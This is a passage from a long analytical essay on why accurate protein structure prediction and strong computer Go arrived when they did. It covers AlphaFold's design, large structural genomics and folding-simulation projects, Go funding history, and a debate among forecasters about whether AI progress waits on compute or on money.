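where a and b are quantities the network calculates from what it knows about each pair. If i and j are both close to k, they cannot be far from each other. Third positions had misled the early correlation methods, while AlphaFold uses them to check whether its distances are consistent.

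Another new part, invariant point attention, passes information between residues based on their current positions in space. Rotating the whole protein does not change the result, so the network does not have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein. Treating the residues as free-floating bodies also makes it easier to correct one section without disturbing the rest.

Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold, retrained the network and compared its accuracy on 87 CASP targets and 2,261 other protein chains. Many components contributed to accuracy. Running the network repeatedly on its own output improved accuracy substantially and added little training time. Either of AlphaFold's two ways of updating triangles, one with attention and one without, was enough for high accuracy, but using both was better.

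Some components turned out to be unnecessary. A final adjustment using a physical model of the atoms removed impossible details but did not make the structures more accurate. Averaging over several runs, which DeepMind did during the competition, made little or no difference and took eight times as long.

AlphaFold's network needed more layers for some proteins than for others. It reached the final structure of one bacterial protein within its first few layers, but kept rearranging a coronavirus protein called ORF8 through nearly all of them. A smaller version on older hardware might therefore have predicted easier structures well and still failed on the hardest.

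### Whether accurate prediction needed a special design

Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out most of these special parts. It consists almost entirely of standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, table of residue pairs or triangle updates. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them towards a structure in several hundred small steps. It has no built-in rule for rotation, so its developers randomly rotated the training structures until the network learned to handle any orientation.

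They compared it with other systems on 70 whole proteins from the 2020 CASP competition. AlphaFold's scores are lower in this comparison than in the competition, partly because CASP usually scores each domain of a protein separately.

| System | Input | Mean GDT_TS | Median GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | Alignment | 56 | 57 |
| ESMFold | Language model | 62 | 71 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | Language model | 64 | 70 |
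| RoseTTAFold2 (2023) | Alignment | 74 | 82 |
| AlphaFold (2020) | Alignment | 78 | 86 |

SimpleFold was much less accurate than AlphaFold, but it lacked an alignment as well as AlphaFold's special design, so the gap can't be attributed to the design alone. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it gets its information about a sequence from a protein language model, a network that has learned how residues vary across a huge collection of proteins. The two were about equally accurate, even though only ESMFold keeps a table of residue pairs. A special design may therefore be unnecessary once a network has enough other help.

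SimpleFold's largest version was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly nine million structures predicted by AlphaFold and ESMFold. Those predictions could have passed on much of what the more specialized models had learned. An early team would have had only experimental structures to train on. Wang and colleagues at Apple also trained a medium-sized version on different amounts of data, starting with experimental structures alone, and found that accuracy tended to rise as they added predicted ones.

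SimpleFold's success is therefore weak evidence that a standard network could have matched AlphaFold in 2020. A better test would train a plain transformer on the alignments and experimental structures that AlphaFold had, and then on its own confident predictions. If it scored close to AlphaFold, that would suggest DeepMind's specialized components reduced the data and computation needed but weren't essential.

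The results for RoseTTAFold suggest that the last gains in accuracy were hard even for experts who knew they were possible. In Apple's test, the 2021 version averaged 22 points behind AlphaFold, a much wider gap than its early reputation suggests. Apple chose the alignment software, which may have lowered the score. The 2023 version came within 4 points, nearly three years after DeepMind's result.

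DeepMind had to invent much of the design behind its 2020 result, unlike its 2018 one, and did so in about eighteen months between competitions. Most of those inventions did not depend on a recent discovery in biology, and the geometry of triangles was long established, so a larger effort might have found them sooner. But both AlphaFold and SimpleFold rely heavily on attention. A team using published methods could have reached the same accuracy in about 2018 or 2019 at the earliest. Before 2017, it would have had to invent something like the transformer or find a design that worked without one.

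## Large protein projects that did not solve prediction

From the late 1990s, long before DeepMind began working on proteins, governments, IBM and a private laboratory spent large sums on projects meant to provide the shape of almost any protein or to work out how proteins fold. None produced a method close to AlphaFold's accuracy, so these projects help test whether a lack of money delayed accurate prediction.

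| Project | Dates | Cost | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Structure Initiative (US) | 2000–2015 | About $1 billion | Measure a structure in each protein family |
| Protein 3000 (Japan) | 2002–2006 | Japan's most expensive life-science project up to then | Measure 3,000 structures |
| Blue Gene (IBM) | Announced in 1999 | $100 million | Simulate folding on a new supercomputer |
| Folding@home | From 2000 | Mostly donated computer time | Simulate folding on volunteers' computers |
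| Anton (D. E. Shaw Research) | From 2008 | Privately funded | Simulate folding on specially designed chips |

### One structure per family

The Protein Structure Initiative and Protein 3000 were part of a movement called structural genomics. Its supporters wanted to sort proteins into families by sequence, measure at least one structure in each family, and use the measured structures to model the other members. In homology modelling, as this is called, a program lines up a protein's sequence with that of a relative whose structure is known, copies the relative's backbone, and rebuilds the parts that differ. The method works only if the relative is similar enough to copy from.

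The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) discussed the Protein Structure Initiative with researchers in 1998 (*Protein Structure Initiative Meeting*) and launched it in 2000. In a mission statement, NIGMS (2007) described the long-range goal as making the structures of most proteins "easily obtainable from knowledge of their corresponding DNA sequences". AlphaFold later came close to that goal with a different method.

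The best account of the spending is NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, which outside scientists wrote in 2007. It gives $341 million for 2000 to 2004 and a projected $425 million for the second phase, which ended in 2010 and was followed by a third. According to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, the programme received about $70 million a year from 2000 to 2013. At that rate, fifteen years would cost about $1 billion.

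Much of the early money went on automation. According to Science (2008), Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years in the early 1990s solving the structure of one large protein, GroEL. By 2008, the centre he ran was solving about 180 structures a year, though most were easier than GroEL. The programme's supporters said the cost of a structure had fallen from $250,000 to $66,000, while the 2007 panel put it at nearly $100,000.

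*Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that the programme had produced more than 9,400 structures by its end. The American centres in the paper's table account for only about 6,900, so the larger figure may include work by partners.

Japan's project was shorter and had a simpler target. The education and science ministry funded it from 2002 to 2006, according to *TP Atlas*, a paper on its successor. The project aimed for 3,000 new structures in five years and produced 3,199. *The evolution of structural genomics* (Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2022) credits it with 1,192 unique families, against 597 for the American programme. But the American figure matches a count that stopped in January 2005, before most of that programme's structures existed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which project was more productive.

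### How much of the new material was really new

A protein structure can be new because it is the first from its family or because it has a fold (an overall arrangement of helices and sheets) that nobody has seen before. New folds are much rarer, because many families that look unrelated share the same fold.

Chandonia and Brenner (2006), in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, compared the centres with ordinary laboratories. Both belonged to one of the American centres, but their results are not especially favourable to the programme. In the year to January 2005, structural genomics centres worldwide solved the first structure for about half of the protein families that gained one, but only about a fifth of all new structures. The centres' share of new folds was much smaller.

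| Source, since 2000 | New folds | Share of new folds |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Structure Initiative | 48 | 14% |
| RIKEN, the main Japanese centre | 10 | 3% |
| Other structural genomics centres | 6 | 2% |
| Ordinary laboratories | 269 | 81% |

The fold counts stop in May 2004, when most of the American centres had produced less than half the structures they would have by January 2005. Even so, the centres were finding fewer new shapes than their planners had hoped. In 2000 Brenner and Michael Levitt had predicted that avoiding relatives of known proteins could raise the share of structures with a new fold or superfamily (a group of distantly related families) to about 40%. The American centres reached 16%, compared with 4% for ordinary laboratories.

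The programme was also better value for new families than for new folds. A new family cost the American centres about $1.0 million, compared with $1.5–5.5 million in ordinary laboratories. A new fold or superfamily cost them $2.2 million, compared with $2.0–7.3 million. Chandonia and Brenner warn that the costs for ordinary laboratories are rough extrapolations.

It's also unclear how many of these structures would have been solved without the centres. The number of families gaining a first structure had levelled off at about 20 a month in 1999 and stayed there after the centres opened. Ordinary laboratories were solving fewer of these first structures, and the centres made up the difference. The 2007 panel linked this decline to the centres' growth, which would suggest that ordinary laboratories had left such work to them. According to Science, a study by Levitt found that the decline had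 started earlier and that the programme reversed it. If Levitt was right, most of the centres' new families were a real gain.

### The dispute over its value

In *An idea whose time has gone* (2007), the structural biologist Gregory Petsko called for the American programme to close. He argued that a structure is useful mainly to people already studying what the protein does, and asked, "Do we really need a catalog of structures?" Homology models were not very accurate when two proteins shared less than about half their sequence, which was most of the time. Petsko said the programme cost $60 million a year, which could have paid for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

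The NIGMS panel reached a similar conclusion that December. It praised the automation and the number of new structures, but judged the large centres "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". It also thought the programme could never finish. One analysis had sorted 10 million known protein sequences into 300,000 groups, only about 10,000 of which had a known structure. The American programme had supplied about 1,500 of those, or half a percent of all the groups. At the four large centres' combined rate of about 540 structures a year, covering the remaining groups would have taken more than 500 years, and sequencing kept adding new ones.

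Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most new families were tiny and most new sequences belonged to families already known. Measuring the large families first could therefore cover a good share of proteins without covering every family. John Moult, who runs CASP, called the panel's complaint about the accuracy of homology models "a complete red herring", because the programme was meant to let people apply existing modelling methods to more proteins, not to improve the methods. By one estimate, its structures had made over 40,000 extra models possible.

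European structural biologists also answered Petsko. In *An idea whose time has come* (2007), Banci, Baumeister, Heinemann and colleagues pointed to the improved laboratory methods and argued that a larger database would produce better models. Petsko still disagreed in 2013, when NIGMS announced that it would wind the programme down.

AlphaFold has changed this argument. Standley and colleagues argue that critics judged Protein 3000 too early, because deep learning depended directly on the coverage that structural genomics set out to provide. Although one of these researchers had worked at the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank during the project, their basic point is sound. The critics were asking what biologists could learn from each structure, and did not foresee a program that would learn from all of them together.

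AlphaFold probably did not depend heavily on these projects, however. Even if all 9,400 American structures were distinct chains that nobody else would ever have measured, the 2018 archive would have been only about 16% smaller without them, the size it had reached about two years earlier. Leaving out all of the roughly 14,000 structures that structural genomics produced worldwide would have set it back by about three years. OpenFold reached most of its final accuracy with a random sample of 10,000 chains, so a loss of this size would probably have reduced AlphaFold's accuracy only slightly. The loss of variety might have mattered more, but ordinary laboratories had found most of the new folds.

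The American programme also helped prediction by supplying most of the test proteins for CASP in the mid-2000s. Its centres released many structures on a predictable schedule, which suited the competition's timetable. Better tests helped researchers see which methods worked but did not give them a new one.

### Why simulating folding was so expensive

A simulation starts with the position of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. The program uses a force field, a set of formulas for how atoms attract and repel one another, to calculate the force on each atom. It moves every atom slightly, recalculates the forces, and repeats. In principle, this method doesn't need related sequences or solved structures to learn from.

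The steps have to be short because the bonds between atoms vibrate quickly. If a step is too long, atoms overshoot and the simulation breaks down. The folding simulations in *FF12MC*, a paper on one force field, used steps of one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Even the fastest proteins take microseconds to fold, as *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* notes, and many take milliseconds or seconds.

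Suppose the protein and its water contain 30,000 atoms, each with about 400 others close enough to matter. Counting each pair once gives 6 million pairs, and at 50 operations per pair, one step takes about 300 million operations.

| Folding time | Steps | Operations | Time available per step to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 10^9 | 3 × 10^17 | 32 milliseconds |
| 1 millisecond | 10^12 | 3 × 10^20 | 32 microseconds |
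| 1 second | 10^15 | 3 × 10^23 | 32 nanoseconds |

By this estimate, simulating one protein for ten milliseconds takes as much arithmetic as training AlphaFold. Simulating a protein that folds in a second would take a hundred times as much. Each protein would also need its own simulation, whereas AlphaFold is trained once for all the proteins it predicts.

Buying more processors doesn't solve the difficulty shown in the last column. Each step depends on the one before, so a team can't run the first half of the simulation on one computer and the second half on another. It can only divide the atoms within each step among processors, which must then exchange positions before the next step begins. To simulate a second of folding in a year, they would have to complete each step, including the exchange, in 32 nanoseconds, during which light travels less than ten metres.

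The force field is a separate source of error. Folded proteins are usually only slightly more stable than unfolded ones, so small errors in the force field can change which shape is most stable in the simulation. Suppose a 100-residue protein is 5 kilocalories per mole more stable folded than unfolded, a fairly typical value. An error of just 0.05 kilocalories per mole per residue, always in the same direction, would cancel that difference, and a faster computer would not correct it.

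### Blue Gene, Folding@home and Anton

IBM announced Blue Gene in December 1999 as a five-year, $100 million project. Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, reported that the machine would perform more than a quadrillion operations a second, 500 times as many as any existing computer, and would first be used to study how proteins fold. About 50 researchers were to work on the machine and the folding problem, according to an internal announcement that IBM employee Cecchi (1999) reposted in *Blue Gene (IBM research project)*.

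The original design had about a million processors, or more than 30 for every atom in the example above. Keeping so many processors busy on one small protein would have been very hard. IBM changed the design and sold the machines for many kinds of science. The large system it built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a centre of nuclear weapons research, was due to run at roughly a quarter of the speed announced in 1999. Blue Gene succeeded as a line of supercomputers but did not lead to accurate structure prediction.

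Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, used home computers instead. Volunteers' machines were too slow and too poorly connected to share one long simulation, so the project ran thousands of short ones separately. This can work because folding is partly a matter of chance. If a protein takes an average time τ to fold, and folds in a single random jump, the share of simulations that fold within a shorter time t is

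1 − e^(−t/τ), or about t/τ.

For a protein that folds in 10 microseconds on average, 10,000 simulations of 10 nanoseconds each would produce about ten folding events. For one that takes 10 milliseconds, the full set of simulations would have to be run about 100 times to produce one event. Real folding also has intermediate stages, and a very short simulation may end before the chain could pass through them. Running many short simulations was better suited to studying how small proteins fold than to predicting large, unknown structures.

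D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory founded by the investor David Shaw, worked directly on reducing the computing time per simulation step. Its Anton machines use chips designed only for molecular simulation. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, a review of prediction methods, reports that they outperform conventional computers by a factor of ten or more.

Anton produced the best results of the three. In 2011 Shaw's group published simulations, covering 0.1 to 1.0 milliseconds, of twelve small proteins chosen because they fold quickly. *Protein folding*, a critical review of the field, reports that the proteins folded to their natural shapes and unfolded again. This was a success for the physics, because the program was not steered towards the known answers. But the review also reports that the unfolded chains formed too many internal hydrogen bonds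 compared with experiments, so a force field could apparently find the right final shape while getting part of the process wrong.

These proteins were also among the easiest to simulate. CASP targets are often much larger, and most proteins fold far more slowly. *Combined approaches* describes one way to make simulation more useful for prediction, which is to steer it with contacts inferred from the protein's sequence. Simulations steered this way produced accurate structures for some small proteins at CASP, but they relied on the kind of evolutionary data that AlphaFold uses as well as on physics.

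### Whether the same money could have bought prediction

Blue Gene is the clearest case of money and computing going to a method that could not yet predict protein structures accurately. A machine with the speed IBM announced, running at 17% of that speed, could have completed AlphaFold's final training run in about seven months. At a quarter of that rate, the run would have taken a little over two years. Nobody in 2005 knew what network to train or how to divide the training among so many processors. But the hardware budget was large enough for such a run, and IBM had chosen protein folding to showcase the machine.

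IBM's $100 million and the billion dollars spent on the Protein Structure Initiative did not produce a good predictor, so generous funding was not sufficient by itself. But hardly any of this money paid for programs that learned to predict structures. The 2007 panel found that the initiative had spent only a small fraction as much on computational methods as on experiments, and thought this might have reduced the value of its data. Five percent of the budget for the initiative's first two phases would have been $38 million, enough to fund a team like AlphaGo's for several years.

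That reply is fair, and it limits what these projects can show. They tested whether more structures would be enough for existing modelling methods and whether faster computers would make physical simulation practical, but not what a large team working on neural networks could have done with the same data.

Still, how people spent the money is evidence of how they would have spent more. The American programme added two small modelling centres in its second phase, mainly to improve homology models. The 2007 panel asked for more work on prediction and gave the lack of "accurate physical descriptions of atomic interactions" as its example of a fundamental shortcoming. AlphaFold succeeded without a detailed physical model of those interactions. If NIGMS had followed the panel's advice and spent another $38 million on prediction in 2008, much of it would probably have gone on better force fields.

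## Why so little money went to computer Go and structure prediction

The large protein projects had plenty of money but spent little of it on prediction. Computer Go never had that much money. Until 1998, essentially every program in the tournaments was one person's work, according to computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer* (1998). Team programs first appeared that year, and the largest teams had four members.

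### Go programmers and the Ing prize

Computer Go was a small field. Eight programs entered the first world championship in 1985, six of them from Taiwan, and the winner received $2,500. From 1999 to 2001, the international events listed in the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* each drew 6 to 18 programs.

Some programmers worked on Go full time, including most of those who wrote the leading entries at the 2000 championship. But their position was often precarious. Fungo's programmer, whose program was one of the stronger ones, was 34 and had no job in 1998. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, spent the year before the 2000 championship on other projects, so the program hardly improved.

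Ing Chang-ki, a Taiwanese businessman who promoted Go, offered the largest sum, NT$40 million (then over US$1 million), for a program that could beat a professional. The winner of each year's computer tournament received NT$200,000 (about US$5,000) and could earn further prizes by beating young trainees at ever smaller handicaps in the Ing Challenge. To collect the full amount, a program had to win four out of seven even games against a professional, with three hours for each side, according to computer-go.info.

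The offer ended in 2000. According to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, the last winner, Wulu, lost all three of its games with a nine-stone handicap. Nobody had collected the million dollars (Taipei Times, 2006).

A prize like this pays only the winner, and only at the end, so it could not fund a team during the years of work beforehand. According to computer-go.info in 1998, there was "little prospect" of a program reaching the top prize for at least ten years. A programmer who put the chance of winning by 2000 at one in twenty would have valued the prize at about $50,000, roughly one person's annual salary. By the earlier estimates, the prize also expired at least three years before a $10 million machine could have trained even the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. That nobody won it is therefore poor evidence that money could not have helped.

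### Japan's Fifth Generation project

One much better-funded project, Japan's Fifth Generation, did work on Go. The country's trade and industry ministry funded it from 1982 to 1992 to develop computers that could reason by logic. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, with around 100 young engineers. A strong Go program was one of the original goals, according to *Joseki Search, Parallel Computation and Computer Go* (Shyu, 1993).

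Go's share of the money was probably small. *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications* (Nitta and Wong, 1993) lists the Go program, GOG, as one of seven parallel applications. Three of the other six concerned proteins, including a folding simulator, so the project did some work on both of the problems that DeepMind later took on. But even 1% of the total budget would have been about $4 million, a large sum for a Go program at the time.

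GOG imitated how a person thinks about the board. It sorted the stones into connected strings, then nearby strings into groups, and then groups into looser families. It used twelve kinds of expert knowledge, such as standard corner openings and ways to cut groups apart, to propose moves and score them. It then added up the scores for each point and played at the point with the highest total. Extra processors ran local searches, such as checking whether a string could escape capture. GOG ran five to seven times faster on sixteen processors than on one.

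The resulting program was weaker than an average human player, but Nitta and Wong considered it top-class because a version for ordinary computers had won two games and lost three in a tournament that included the previous year's best programs.

Nitta and Wong doubted that a faster machine would be enough. They wrote that looking seven moves ahead would take 10 million times as much work in Go as in chess, but their figures of 150 possible moves in Go and 30 in chess give a ratio of 5^7, or about 78,000. On the long-run trend, computing prices would have taken roughly 20 years to fall by a factor of 78,000 and 28 years to fall by a factor of 10 million. But a deeper search would have helped little without a good way to judge the resulting positions, and Nitta and Wong suspected that Go programs really needed better ways to represent human knowledge.

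That view was reasonable in 1993, but it led researchers away from the methods that eventually worked. The project's designers had chosen logic programming over neural networks. Giving Go a larger share of the budget would probably have paid for more rules.

### Why IBM paid for chess

Deep Blue had no more obvious commercial use than a Go program. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the win over Kasparov led to no practical application or spin-off, and IBM soon retired the machine. The win was presumably good publicity for a company that sold computers, but a win at Go could have been too.

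The more important difference was that a sponsor could predict what extra hardware would achieve in chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, explained this in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). In the late 1970s, programmers at Northwestern University moved their chess program to a supercomputer. They had thought it played at the level of a keen club player, rated 1,400 to 1,600, but it won a tournament against people rated 1,800 to 2,000. Later measurements showed that searching one move deeper added 200 to 300 rating points. Hsu said this steady relationship first made him believe that a computer could reach the top in chess.

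Nobody could draw a similar graph for Go in 1997. Two months after Deep Blue's win, the New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) called the machine's approach "powerless against the intricacies of Go". A company considering a Go machine would first have had to pay for research into methods, with no way to tell how long that would take.

### Hsu's plan for a Go machine

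By 2007 Hsu was at Microsoft Research Asia and thought Deep Blue's approach could produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years.

The first was to examine fewer moves. Chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which stops analysing a move once it is clearly worse than another. This reduces the effective number of choices at each turn to about its square root. Null-move pruning simulates a player skipping a turn, and abandons the line if that player would still be far ahead. Hsu estimated that using both would reduce the number of choices to its fourth root. With 200 legal moves, that would leave about 3.8, fewer than the six or so that remain in chess with alpha-beta pruning alone. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then look 12 moves ahead in Go.

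Judging the positions at the end of those lines was harder. A program has to work out which groups of stones the opponent can capture, and each group may need a search of 1,000 to a million positions. A typical game can have more than ten such groups at once, and they may affect one another. Hsu proposed storing the result for each group and reusing it until a move nearby changed the situation. He hoped a program could then judge a whole board by searching at most a million positions.

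The last step was to build hardware that could do this much computation, which meant searching about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. Newer technology could make a single chip 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, combining 480 of these chips would provide another factor of 100, and ten more years of chip progress would provide the remaining factor of 100.

Hsu also had a "gut feeling" that a trillion positions a second would be enough. Deep Blue searched 200 million, and the first two factors alone would have raised that to 2 trillion. If Hsu was right about that, a company could have built a sufficiently fast machine almost immediately.

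Microsoft did not commit to building a full-scale machine. Hsu was organising a project for graduate students to test the ideas, and a full-scale effort was to follow if they worked. It seems that no full-scale machine was built, and the program that beat a professional eight years later used a different method.

Microsoft's caution looks sensible in hindsight. A critic at the time, in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, thought Monte Carlo methods were obviously more promising, and the strongest programs of the next several years used them. Hsu's plan depended on storing and reusing the results of local fights, a technique that had never worked well in chess. In programs such as MoGo, even much more search could leave mistakes in those fights uncorrected.

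Microsoft also had a small Go project in Cambridge. In 2004, according to Suzanne Ross, a writer at Microsoft Research, it involved a university professor, a PhD student and the Microsoft scientist Thore Graepel. The project led to the 2006 move predictor, which was much closer to AlphaGo's approach than Hsu's machine was. Graepel later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo.

### Many protein groups working separately

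Structure prediction was not neglected in the way computer Go was. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that dozens of academic groups worked on it, with probably a low number of hundreds of researchers in total. At $100,000 each, 100 to 300 researchers would cost $10–30 million a year in salaries alone. DeepMind's first protein team had about ten researchers.

AlQuraishi, who had competed in that year's CASP, called DeepMind's win "a serious indictment of academic science". He thought academic groups collectively had plenty of expertise and a fair amount of computing, but did not work together. Many kept their methods secret until the CASP results came out, so the field effectively shared its progress only once every two years.

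In the 2018 competition, Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances between residues but used a simple procedure to build structures from them. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, predicted only contacts but had a much more sophisticated building procedure. AlQuraishi thought that a system combining the two groups' knowledge might have rivalled AlphaFold.

He also blamed a lack of software engineers. Academic laboratories employed almost none at competitive salaries, even though training large networks is largely an engineering problem. DeepMind's engineers and computers let it try more ideas and drop the bad ones sooner. Its team first tried complicated ways of assembling structures from fragments, then found halfway through the competition that the simpler method of adjusting the chain to fit the predicted distances worked just as well.

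More money could have paid for engineers, but it would not necessarily have changed how the groups worked. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) attributes DeepMind's success first to the talents of the particular people involved, and then to organisation more than resources. DeepMind's researchers stayed in the same job for years, had few administrative duties and worked towards one result. University laboratories train students, who leave, and who would still have needed papers of their own to build a career if every laboratory's grant had been doubled.

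Comparing ten people at DeepMind with hundreds elsewhere is somewhat unfair to the academics, though. The first AlphaFold built on about seven years of their work on coevolution, and they had published the important parts. AlQuraishi himself later pointed out that a slower, more scattered effort than DeepMind's might have produced a wider range of ideas, some of them useful for other problems.

### Why drug companies stayed out

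AlQuraishi was much harsher about the drug industry, which he said had spent "virtually no resources" on predicting structures. The problem mattered far more to drug companies than to Google's parent company, Alphabet, yet Alphabet had solved more of it. He compared this to a drug company suddenly beating every technology company at image recognition, which would seem absurd.

The companies cared about protein structures, and some had private collections of measured structures that rivalled the Protein Data Bank for certain protein families. They would pay for structures they could trust, but not for research into general prediction methods.

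That preference was easier to defend than AlQuraishi's first essay suggests. As he explains in his second, most of the cost of a new drug comes in the later stages of development, so even instant, perfect structures would not change the economics much. Chemists designing a drug usually need to see the protein with the drug molecule attached, often to an accuracy better than 1 Å. AlphaFold predicted the protein alone and was not that precise. A rough prediction from the methods of 2010 would have been much less useful to them.

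AlQuraishi complained that drug companies had no broad research groups like those technology companies use to attract talented people. He thought such a group would have worked on structure prediction for its scientific importance, whether or not it led to a drug. This is plausible, but a company deciding in 2010 whether to fund this work would have seen almost no progress on the hardest proteins since about 2002. It would also have had trouble keeping the benefit to itself if its researchers published the method.

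### Why DeepMind began when it did

DeepMind and the Fifth Generation project both paid for work on Go because they had a general technology to test. Silver and Hassabis described games as a good testing ground for flexible algorithms that could be useful elsewhere, so DeepMind had reason to work on Go even without selling a Go program. The Fifth Generation researchers had said they chose Go to test their methods for processing knowledge.

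DeepMind's technology was deep learning, and Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has said the project began around 2014 to test how well a deep neural network could play Go. But the company already employed a computer Go expert, Aja Huang, whose program Erica had beaten Zen in 2010. He had been there since 2012, according to Taiwan Today.

The two-year gap suggests that DeepMind needed more than money and a Go expert to start work on Go. Deep networks had a major success in image recognition in late 2012, and by 2014 they were an obvious thing to try. However, Google also bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave it access to far more computing. It is unclear from the dates alone whether deep networks or Google's purchase mattered more.

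The protein project followed a similar pattern. Hassabis has said that DeepMind prefers problems with clear objectives and measures of success. CASP had offered both since 1994, but the kind of work involved changed later. AlQuraishi wrote that by the late 2010s structure prediction had become almost entirely a machine-learning problem, and machine learning was DeepMind's speciality. DeepMind proposed its project in about 2016, the year Xu's group showed that deep networks could greatly improve contact prediction.

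### Which explanation fits best

The lack of a commercial return probably kept many companies away, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM paid for Deep Blue without a product to sell, and DeepMind paid for AlphaGo. Direct profits might have mattered more to drug companies, where research on structure prediction had to compete with work on particular drugs.

Low prestige is a weaker explanation. Hassabis said Go had been the "grand challenge, or holy grail" of AI since Deep Blue's victory, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). He had a reason to make the achievement sound important, but Go was already attracting researchers in 1998, when almost half the papers submitted to an international conference on computers and games were reportedly about it. Structure prediction was one of the best-known problems in biochemistry.

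The small size of academic grants mattered more for protein structure prediction than for Go. A successful protein team needed engineers, large training runs and the freedom to discard months of work. In Go, a university group could have tested larger neural networks on a single graphics card by 2008.

The remaining explanation is that funders believed the problems were not ready. If slow progress kept them away, they should have arrived when it sped up, and to a large extent they did. Corporate money for Go became substantial only after deep networks had shown promise in 2014. DeepMind turned to proteins at about the time deep networks started working on structure prediction. Slow progress was therefore part of the reason spending was low, though low spending also slowed progress.

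Before about 2006, the funders' doubts were mostly justified. The hardware needed to train AlphaGo would have been too expensive, extra processing power did little to strengthen existing Go programs, and the best-funded attempt had produced a program that was weaker than the average player. Predictions for the hardest proteins had barely improved since about 2002. Extra money would have gone largely to the methods that experts then favoured, such as hand-written rules for Go and physical simulation for proteins.

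The doubts are harder to defend for Go between 2006 and 2014. Monte Carlo tree search had made faster hardware useful again, and Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, yet no large company built a team like AlphaGo's. Microsoft could easily have afforded one, and it already employed Hsu, who wanted to build a champion, and Graepel, who was teaching computers to predict expert moves. In protein prediction, the comparable period began around 2011, when coevolution methods started to produce recognisable structures for large protein families. The field had hundreds of researchers by then, and funding one large team with its own engineers would probably have helped more than dividing the same amount among the existing groups.

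## Do ideas wait for computing power, or for money?

Microsoft could have paid for a large Go team in 2008, but whether that team would have succeeded depends on how researchers find new methods. If they do it mainly by trying things on faster computers, the team would have had to wait for the hardware, but if it mainly takes time spent on the problem, hiring more people would have produced the result sooner. Forecasters of AI progress have argued over this at length, often using Go as an example.

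### Small fields and sudden jumps

In a 2021 discussion with colleagues, Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in playing strength to "extremely little investment in playing better go" beforehand. Because few people had worked on the problem, a well-equipped newcomer could make many improvements at once. Christiano argued that when a problem is worth a lot of money, many people work on it and make each improvement as it becomes possible, so progress is gradual. If this explanation is right, some of the improvements behind AlphaGo could probably have been made in 2010.

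Protein structure prediction fits the theory less well. Dozens of groups worked on it, yet the best score on the hardest targets stayed flat for ten years and then rose by nearly 30 points between 2018 and 2020. The field may still have been small in the relevant ways, since the groups worked separately and drug companies didn't fund them. But the theory doesn't predict much if its defenders can always find, after a jump, some sense in which the field was small.

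A reader of the debate made a more general version of this objection. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers started, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Similarly, computer Go was a tiny field in 2014, while research on neural networks, which supplied AlphaGo's most important parts, was much larger. Whether AlphaGo came from a neglected field depends on how broadly one defines the field.

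Another reader answered that the theory predicts bigger jumps in narrower fields, because a broad field averages out the jumps in its parts. Christiano answered that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and improves faster, so people can see the change coming. In Go, the warning was short. A deep network playing without search matched a leading search program in December 2014, and AlphaGo beat a professional ten months later. In protein prediction, the deep networks of 2016 gave about four years' warning.

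Yudkowsky doubts that such warnings are worth much. In a separate exchange with Christiano, he argued that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that other people had published and tested AlphaGo's main parts years before. The commenter thought it took one group that happened to have the funding, time, computers and knowledge to combine them. This overstates how long the parts had existed, since the deep networks were less than a year old and DeepMind had to work out the value network. But money could plausibly help in this way, by making it more likely that a single group has everything it needs.

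The reader who raised the boundary problem also suggested that Christiano might have reversed cause and effect. A field with many small improvements to make attracts people because each of them can make progress and get paid for it, while a field that depends on a few large discoveries stays small. On this view, Go was neglected because steady progress was hard, and spending more on it might have achieved nothing.

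That is a fair description of Go before 2006. It fits the following years less well, because the field stayed small even after tree search had made steady progress possible. Christiano's explanation seems to fit those years better.

### Software that follows hardware

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked forecasts that rely on the growth of computing power. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied that such forecasts are right to give computing the most weight. Over the history of AI, the available computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Faster computers improve results directly, let researchers run more experiments, and make it worthwhile to develop methods that need a lot of computing. Shulman therefore thinks that much of what looks like progress in software results from progress in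 hardware.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that ideas accumulate even when the number of researchers stays constant. Ten people who each have one good idea a year will have had a hundred after ten years. Shulman agreed that when computing and labour rise together, the historical record alone can't show which mattered more. The evidence has to come from experiments that separate them, such as Christiano's chess comparison, although its result depends on which year's playing strength is the target. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, noted that modern chess programs beat old ones even on the same old machines, as long as the machines have enough memory to load them.

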